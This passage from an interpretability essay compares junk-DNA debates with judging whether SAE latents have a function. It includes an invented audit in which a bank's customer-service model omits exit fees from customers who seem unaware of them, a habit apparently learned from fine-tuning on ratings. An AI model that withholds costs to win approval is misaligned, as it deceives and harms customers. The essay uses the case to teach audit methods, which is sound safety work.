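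Training has no population size in this sense, but gradient noise has a partly similar effect. Each update uses a small batch of examples, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data. Let $g$ be the average gradient on a weight, $\sigma$ the spread of the gradient between examples, $B$ the batch size and $T$ the number of steps. If $g$ stays constant, it moves the weight by $\eta g T$ in total, while independent noise moves it by roughly $\eta\sigma\sqrt{T/B}$. The consistent movement is larger only if

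$$g > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{BT}}$$

The product $BT$, the number of examples processed, acts a little like $N_e$. With $\sigma = 1$, training reliably follows gradients above 0.001 with a million examples and above 0.0001 with 100 million. But neutral DNA drifts, whereas gradient noise moves only weights that affect the output on some inputs.

Weight decay removes small contributions more systematically. Suppose that the error rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$ when a weight $\theta$ moves away from its best value $\theta^*$, and that weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$. Training then settles at

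$$\theta = \frac{h}{h + \lambda}\,\theta^*$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $h = 1$, the weight keeps 99% of its best value. If the weight matters on only one input in 10,000 ($h = 0.0001$), it keeps about 1%. Weight decay can therefore eliminate a part that is useful but rarely needed. These figures are for simple gradient descent. Methods such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight, which changes the thresholds.

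A network's starting weights are a third source of structure that exists for reasons other than its effects. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) that some networks can fit their data while their weights stay very close to their starting values. The final weights of such a network are mostly determined by random initialization.

### By-products and leftovers

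Palazzo and Lee warn against "hyperadaptationism", the assumption that selection explains nearly every trait. People may be even more tempted to make this kind of assumption about networks, because they know that training reduces error and can easily suppose that each feature helps to reduce it.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, is superposition. They trained small networks with more than enough neurons for their features, and some neurons became polysemantic anyway. When the weights are first set at random, two features may happen to have their largest weight on the same neuron, and they can end up sharing it after training. One cause is a sparsity penalty, which makes each feature's largest weight grow while the others shrink.

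If 100 features each landed on one of 1,000 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 5$$

In their simplest network, training tends to separate two features whose weights on the neuron have the same sign, because each would wrongly trigger the other's output. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output layer replaces it with zero. Separating them would then not reduce the error, so about half of the accidental pairs should survive. Sharing a neuron doesn't help the network, even if both features are useful.

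Other parts are useful for a while and then disappear. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. It then gradually built a general method, adding angles around a circle, and finally lost the memorising parts. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this to show that models can do more than memorise. It is also good evidence that leftover parts can persist for a time. The general method was largely in place well before the memorising parts had gone, so a checkpoint from that period would have contained parts the network was about to lose.

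Nanda and colleagues attribute this cleanup to weight decay, which penalises keeping two solutions when one would do. We shouldn't expect the same cleanup in a network trained with little or no weight decay, or in one whose training stopped early.

A network can lose an ability during training even when that ability works well. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues gave models a task that they could solve either by using examples in the prompt or by remembering facts from training. The models first learned to use the examples, then lost much of this ability and relied on memory instead, while the training error kept falling. In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the later strategy was a hybrid, in which the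 model recalls an answer from memory but also needs that answer to appear in the prompt. The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts, and the earlier one could not develop quickly without the later one. This fits Garson's definition rather well, because the definition allows the members of a population to help one another as well as compete.

Researchers can now follow individual features through training with a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features began to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also measured how much each feature contributed to a task at different checkpoints, which is more informative than tracking whether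 the feature was present. If removing a feature lowered accuracy by 1 point early in training, 20 points in the middle and 1 point at the end, the feature would be a leftover even if it were equally active throughout.

However, a crosscoder trained with the standard sparsity penalty can make a latent shared by two models look as if it belongs to only one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this when they compared base models with their chat versions. A feature that seems to vanish between checkpoints may therefore still be there, so researchers should check with a probe or an ablation.

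### Replaying the history

Biologists mostly have to infer past selection from its results, as they must for the human genome. Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* is one exception, because researchers freeze samples of each population as it evolves and can restart evolution from them. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) revived some of these samples to see whether an unusual ability, growing on citrate in the presence of oxygen, would evolve again. It reappeared mostly in populations restarted from later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

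A researcher who has a network's checkpoints, training data and code can restart training from any saved point and change one thing. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did something like this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some attention heads in BERT-style language models come to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This structure appears abruptly, and the models' grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. When the researchers trained models with a penalty that suppressed the structure, those abilities did not develop properly. Suppressing it only briefly at the start produced better models than ordinary training did, apparently because the structure competes with other useful features.

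An ablation of the finished model could not have shown this, because it tests only what the heads do now, not how they affected the rest of training. The experiment still doesn't quite establish a selected-effect function. It shows what the structure led to, but a selected-effect function must explain why the structure itself arose and persisted. One could test for this by restarting training just before a feature appears and preventing later layers from reading it, leaving everything else unchanged. If the feature forms anyway, its effect on those layers can't be the reason it exists. If it no longer forms, or forms and then decays, that effect probably is the reason.

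The later layers might develop a substitute in the altered run, so researchers would need several runs with and without the block. They would also need access that outside auditors rarely have. But each run could stop after the period when the feature normally appears.

### Old parts in new roles

A part can also acquire its function at one stage of training and serve a different purpose later. Williams imagines a pre-trained model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the correct capital and then switch to a wrong one, because a wrong answer is the more likely continuation. Suppose a feature detects the writer's ignorance and triggers this switch. In pre-training, the feature's function would be to produce believable mistakes.

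Suppose developers train the model further to give truthful answers. The feature might disappear. It might remain but have no effect, because training has weakened the weights that read from it. Or the model might start using it to detect when a customer is confused and needs a longer explanation. If training then repaired any damage to this new use, the feature would have a maintenance function different from its original one, as with the *Neurospora* protein that came to help with splicing.

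The old and new uses can also conflict. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology, citing the brain's reward system, which evolved to make animals seek food and sex but can learn to pursue cocaine instead. The ignorance feature might similarly produce helpful explanations in most conversations and believable mistakes in a few. Its history would explain why it does both, but an auditor would still have to test the current model to learn how often the mistakes occur.

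## How to combine the evidence and where the burden of proof lies

Activity, constraint and removal experiments can each produce misleading results about whether a part has a function, and their results often conflict. Researchers therefore need a way to combine the results, and a default assumption about the many parts that nobody has tested properly.

### Why three kinds of evidence pick out different DNA

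Two years after their 80% claim, ENCODE's scientists addressed the disagreement in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014), which compared biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | Share of the genome | Functions it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemical | What happens to the DNA in a given type of cell | Over 75% for RNA; 11% for the exact sites that regulatory proteins touch | Those in cells or conditions that nobody has assayed |
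| Evolutionary | Whether selection has removed changes | 5%, or 12–15% with revised methods | Recent ones, and ones that survive changes in sequence |
| Genetic | What changes when someone alters the DNA | No overall estimate | Those with small effects, rare uses or a backup |

The biochemical share is so large partly because it includes very rare RNA. For polyadenylated RNA, whose abundance is easier to estimate, 70% of the coverage comes from RNA present at less than about one copy per cell. Many assays also mark several hundred bases around a site where a protein touches only 6 to 15. If an assay marks 300 bases around a 10-base site, about 97% of the marked DNA is outside the site. Kellis and colleagues concede that such technical differences don't explain the whole gap. Much of the genome is reproducibly active but seems to evolve neutrally.

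They found that DNA with stronger biochemical signals is generally more conserved, and they are confident that DNA with both strong signals and strong conservation is functional. But they warn that requiring DNA to pass every test would exclude too much. Their examples are from the DNA that controls the β-globin genes, which encode part of haemoglobin. One element, HS2, passes all three tests, since proteins bind to it, it boosts transcription in experiments, and its binding sites are strongly conserved. A second element also binds proteins and boosts transcription, but is barely conserved across mammals.

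A third, HBG1-D, is not conserved either, and it fails the standard test for boosting transcription. It helps switch off the fetal globin genes in adults, which only primates do in this way. A researcher who tested only for boosting would have dismissed it. These elements are well studied and were chosen as illustrations, so they show that a strict rule can miss real functions, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

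### Junk until shown otherwise, or the reverse

Palazzo and Lee also use their null hypothesis as a default label, so they count an RNA "provisionally" as non-functional until the evidence shows otherwise. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues, 2026) also treats junk as the null hypothesis and says that function "must be demonstrated, not assumed".

One argument for this default is that wrongly presuming an RNA has no function is easier to correct than wrongly presuming it has one. A single good experiment can show that an RNA has a function, but no experiment can rule out a function in every cell, at every age and under all conditions. If biologists presumed that every transcript was functional, they could hardly ever show that one was not.

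Mattick, Amaral and colleagues (2023) defend nearly the opposite default in their consensus statement, *Long non-coding RNAs*. They argue that biologists should recognise the stretches of DNA that produce lncRNAs as genuine genes. They begin by noting that a nematode worm has about 1,000 body cells and a human has about 30 trillion, yet both have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Non-coding DNA, and the RNA copied from it, has increased with developmental complexity, so they infer that it holds much of the additional information needed to build more complex organisms.

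They also answer the usual reasons for doubt:

- Many lncRNAs seem rare because only a few types of cell make them, and a sample of whole tissue dilutes those cells. Low levels may even be necessary, because one study found that scarcity kept an lncRNA from acting on the wrong targets.
- Sequence can change while function persists. The RNA in telomerase, which maintains the ends of chromosomes, varies greatly in size and sequence between yeast and mammals but keeps a common core structure.
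- Laboratories can miss harm. Mice without an RNA called BC1 seem healthy in a cage, but their behaviour changes in ways that would be lethal in the wild.

These replies show only that a functional RNA can look like junk. How likely a junk-like RNA is to be functional also depends on how common functional RNAs are to begin with. The argument from complexity is meant to influence our estimate of how common they are, but its proponents have to explain why the lungfish has such an enormous genome. Complexity could also come from using the same proteins in more combinations.

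Mattick and colleagues acknowledge that only a minority of lncRNAs have confident annotations. They count well over 100,000 recorded human lncRNAs and more than 2,000 publications that report validated functions, most of which nobody has followed up in detail. Their consensus does not extend across the whole field. In 2020, Gao, Cai and colleagues, in *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs*, called the fraction of lncRNAs with a biological role "a subject of vigorous debate". Doolittle calls the two sides "functionalists" and "skeptics".

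Part of the dispute disappears if we separate the label an RNA gets in a catalogue from the hypothesis used to test it. For an untested RNA, "function unknown" is a more accurate label than either "functional" or "non-functional". But a test needs a hypothesis that makes a clear prediction. "This RNA does something somewhere" predicts very little, while "this RNA is junk" predicts that removing it will have no more effect than removing a comparable useless RNA. Palazzo and Lee's default is therefore the better null hypothesis. The same policy would suit neural networks. A latent would be labelled "untested" in the dictionary, and an experimenter would presume it incidental to a named behaviour until an intervention showed otherwise.

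### Names that presume a function

The definition of a lncRNA doesn't include function, but Palazzo and Lee suspected that many people take the term to imply it, and asked what the term means if it doesn't. The ambiguity persists in two reviews from 2026. *Long Non-Coding RNAs in Human Disease* introduces lncRNAs as "regulatory RNA molecules" and soon afterwards describes distinguishing functional ones from noise as a key challenge. *Liquid biopsy*, a clinical review, calls them "crucial regulators of gene expression" without limiting the claim to those researchers have tested. Mattick and colleagues proposed raising the minimum length to 500 nucleotides, but *Decoding the lncRNA World* (2026) reports that 200 is still standard.

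Researchers can even treat a gene's name as evidence that it has a function. Cooper and colleagues tested which measurements distinguish functional genes from other DNA. As their functional lncRNAs, they used those with an official gene name, because experts curate the names. They scored each measurement from 0 (genes and background DNA had the same distribution) to 1 (the distributions did not overlap). The best conservation measure scored 0.84 for protein-coding genes, but no conservation measure scored above 0.24 for lncRNAs. Either functional lncRNAs are poorly conserved or many of the named ones have no function, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the annotations may be wrong.

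The word "feature" carries a similar risk. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses it for the relevant variables in a model's computation, which researchers have to posit and discover. By this definition, the model uses every feature. Other researchers call any dictionary item that an SAE has learned a feature. Someone who confuses the two meanings can conclude, without doing an experiment, that the model uses whatever the SAE learned.

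"Latent" makes this slip less likely because it refers to an item in the SAE. The word isn't perfectly neutral, since statisticians also use "latent variable" for a hidden cause, but the description attached to a latent is a bigger problem. "The deception latent" suggests a role in deceiving people, whereas "latent 4,071, active on passages about fraud" describes what someone observed. Mattick and colleagues recommend naming a lncRNA after a known characteristic or function. One of their examples, Gomafu (Japanese for "spotted pattern"), is a good model because it describes an appearance rather than a role.

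### How base rates affect a positive result

The right default depends partly on how many candidates are used. Suppose that a network uses 100 of 1,000 candidate latents for some behaviour. A test correctly detects 80% of the used ones but also gives a positive result for 20% of the incidental ones. These figures are only illustrative. The test will pick out 80 used latents and 180 incidental ones, so the probability that a positive result is right is

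$$\frac{80}{80 + 180} \approx 31\%$$

If we apply a second test with the same error rates to those 260 latents, and its errors are independent of the first test's, 64 used and 36 incidental latents will pass, so 64% of the positives will be correct.

| Share of candidates that are used | Positives that are right after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
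| 50% | 80% | 94% |

A single experiment can reasonably convince someone who thinks that half of lncRNAs are functional, but the same experiment should not convince a sceptic. The true share is unknown. *Transcriptional regulatory functions of nuclear long noncoding RNAs* (2014) estimated that selection preserves only about 5% of lncRNA sequence, but a functional RNA may need only a small part of its sequence. Palazzo and Lee remark that even if only 10% of lncRNAs were functional, this would be a great deal of new biology.

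A model may use most of its latents for something, but it probably uses very few for a behaviour as narrow as hiding a fee from a customer. The claim that a latent is used for a narrow behaviour therefore needs stronger evidence than the claim that it has some use.

The 64% also assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests rarely are. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) combined 22 kinds of annotation and classified 33.3% of the genome as functional. It assumed that the annotations are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a stretch of DNA is functional, knowing one annotation doesn't help us predict the others. But if RNA polymerase transcribes useless DNA, it can produce both an RNA and the histone marks that accompany transcription, and the method would count one accident as two pieces of evidence.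 Cooper and colleagues found that histone marks correlate with both transcription and conservation, and they question whether the marks add independent information. They also point out that researchers discovered many lncRNAs from RNA and chromatin data, so using such data to confirm them is partly circular.

In the example above, suppose that 60% of the incidental latents that passed the first test also pass the second, instead of 20%. Then 108 incidental latents pass both tests along with the 64 used ones, and only 37% of the positives are correct. This could easily happen if the two tests were zero ablation and resampling of the same direction. If that direction overlaps with one the network uses, as in the film-rating example, both interventions disturb the used direction. It is better to choose a second test that would fail for a different reason.

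### One latent from start to finish

The following case and its figures are invented to show how the different kinds of evidence can be combined. An auditor is examining a model that answers a bank's customers. Latent 4,071, whose automated label is "deception", is often active.

"Deception" is too vague to test, so the auditor tests whether the model leaves out an account's exit fee when a customer asks for the total cost. It does so in 12% of 2,000 test conversations. The latent is active in 70% of the conversations, including most of those with a complete answer, so its activity is weak evidence of an omission.

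For a matched null, the auditor next takes 99 other latents that are about equally active in these conversations and sets each to zero in turn. A random network wouldn't work as the null because it can't answer customers at all. None of the 99 latents changes the omission rate by more than 1 percentage point. Setting latent 4,071 to zero lowers it from 12% to 9%, so the permutation formula gives a p-value of 0.01. The auditor picked this latent before measuring any effects. If they had searched the whole dictionary for the largest effect, they would have had to correct for thousands of tests or repeat the experiment on new conversations.

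A drop of 3 points may understate the effect of latent 4,071, because other latents may be compensating. Two become more active when it is set to zero, so the auditor tests them as likely substitutes.

| Latents set to zero | Answers that leave out the fee |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 4,071 | 9% |
| The two substitutes | 11% |
| All three | 2% |
| Three other equally active latents (largest effect in 99 trials) | 10% |

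If the effects added up, removing all three would leave a rate of 8%. It leaves 2%, so the latents must be compensating for one another. The model answers 95% of other questions about accounts correctly, as before, so general damage is a poor explanation. The search for substitutes should also include whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some SAE designs, such as TopK, assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

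The auditor still doesn't know what the latents represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and inserting it can make the model mistake an input for one with the property. The auditor notices that all three latents are most active when the customer seems unaware of the fee. Copying their values into conversations with well-informed customers makes the model explain basic terms and leave out the fee much more often. "Customer seems unaware" is therefore a better description than "deception".

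Averages over ordinary conversations can hide rare uses, so the auditor searches ten million past conversations for the ones where the three latents are most active. In 60 of those, the customer is opening an account for an elderly relative. The auditor writes 500 similar conversations, and the model leaves out the fee in 70% of them, but in only 4% when the three latents are set to zero. If the model behaves the same way in the 60 originals, setting the latents to zero there would change the average omission rate across all ten million conversations by only 0.0004 percentage points.

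To check recurrence, the auditor trains five more SAEs on the same model. Only two contain a close match for latent 4,071, but all five have latents that cover the same three-dimensional region of the activations. The auditor should therefore report the region rather than the single latent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends reporting all equally good explanations instead of picking one. A sister model trained from a different seed has nothing similar, but it may handle such customers differently.

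The developer then provides checkpoints, which show that the three latents were already active before the model was fine-tuned on customers' ratings. At that point, the model left out the fee only 3% of the time, and removing the latents made no difference. The developer repeats the fine-tuning five times while preventing later layers from reading the three latents' directions. The omission rate stays below 4% in four runs and reaches 11% in the fifth through some other route. This suggests that customers gave higher ratings to answers that didn't mention the fee, and that the model usually learned to leave it out through these latents.

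The evidence supports some claims better than others.

| Claim | Verdict | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the three latents together to leave out fees | Well supported | Removing a single different direction that overlaps all three has the same effect, and removing the rest of the three has none |
| The latents represent that the customer seems unaware | Plausible | They respond just as strongly to well-informed customers who write in the same style |
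| Fine-tuning on ratings gave the latents this role | Plausible | In more blocked runs, the omissions usually develop anyway |
| Latent 4,071 is a deception latent | Unsupported | It turns out to control other kinds of false or misleading answer |

Biologists have had to make the kind of revision described in the first row. *Long non-coding RNA-mediated transcriptional interference of a permease gene confers drug tolerance* (2014) reports a series of deletions of stable lncRNAs in fission yeast. Only the deletion of *ncRNA.1343* had an obvious effect on growth. Further experiments showed that this deletion had also altered an unstable RNA transcribed in the opposite direction from the same promoter. Transcription of this second RNA interfered with a nearby gene, while *ncRNA.1343* itself apparently had no function, so the effect on growth was real but had first been attributed to the wrong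 RNA.

### What each mistake costs

If $p$ is the probability that a latent is used, calling it used has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of being wrong. Calling it incidental has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. It is therefore better to treat the latent as used when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

A scientist might consider a false explanation four times as bad as a missed one, because other researchers will build on it. The scientist would then accept an explanation only if it were at least 80% likely to be true, so even the 64% from two independent tests is too low. An auditor might consider it 99 times as bad to miss a latent that makes a model deceive people as to investigate a harmless one. The threshold for investigating is then 1%, so a latent with a 31% chance of being used clearly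 deserves attention.

The two should also combine tests differently. With the earlier figures and independent errors, 1,000 candidates would give these results:

| Rule | Used latents kept | Used latents missed | Incidental latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a latent that passes both tests | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep a latent that passes either test | 96 | 4 | 324 |

The first rule makes sense for a published explanation and the second for an auditor's list of suspects. That list is only useful if the auditor can investigate 420 latents. At a threshold of 1%, the auditor would have to treat all 1,000 latents as suspects before testing any, since each has a 10% chance of being used. In practice, they would have to start with the latents whose misuse could do the most harm.

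Auditors should not always lean towards "used", because a false or incomplete claim of use can make a safety audit fail just as a missed latent can. Suppose the auditor had stopped after the first ablation and reported that latent 4,071 was responsible for the omissions. The bank might have suppressed that latent and approved the model, which would have continued to leave out the fee in 9% of answers.

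A better rule is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim that others will rely on. A scientist who writes that a latent explains a behaviour needs evidence that the model uses it. An auditor who writes that a latent is safe to ignore also needs evidence, and finding that ablation has no effect on ordinary conversations is not enough. Until the auditor has tested rare inputs and the components likely to substitute for the latent, they should report only that they found no use, along with the inputs they tried and the smallest effect they could have detected.

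*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges explanations pragmatically, by how well they help people predict, manipulate and control a system. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, so a researcher at that stage can follow up a latent on very weak evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the necessary precision depends on the purpose. Guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering. But they also want an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps, not just its outputs.

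Pragmatism still requires null models, because a test of usefulness can also give false positives. A latent can also predict behaviour without controlling it. For example, a latent that the model doesn't use might still predict when the model will leave out a fee, much as the film's age predicted the rating in the earlier network. The bank could use that latent to select answers for human review, but suppressing it would not prevent any omissions. The bank would also have to recheck the predictions after every round of training, because training could change the model's behaviour without changing the latent.
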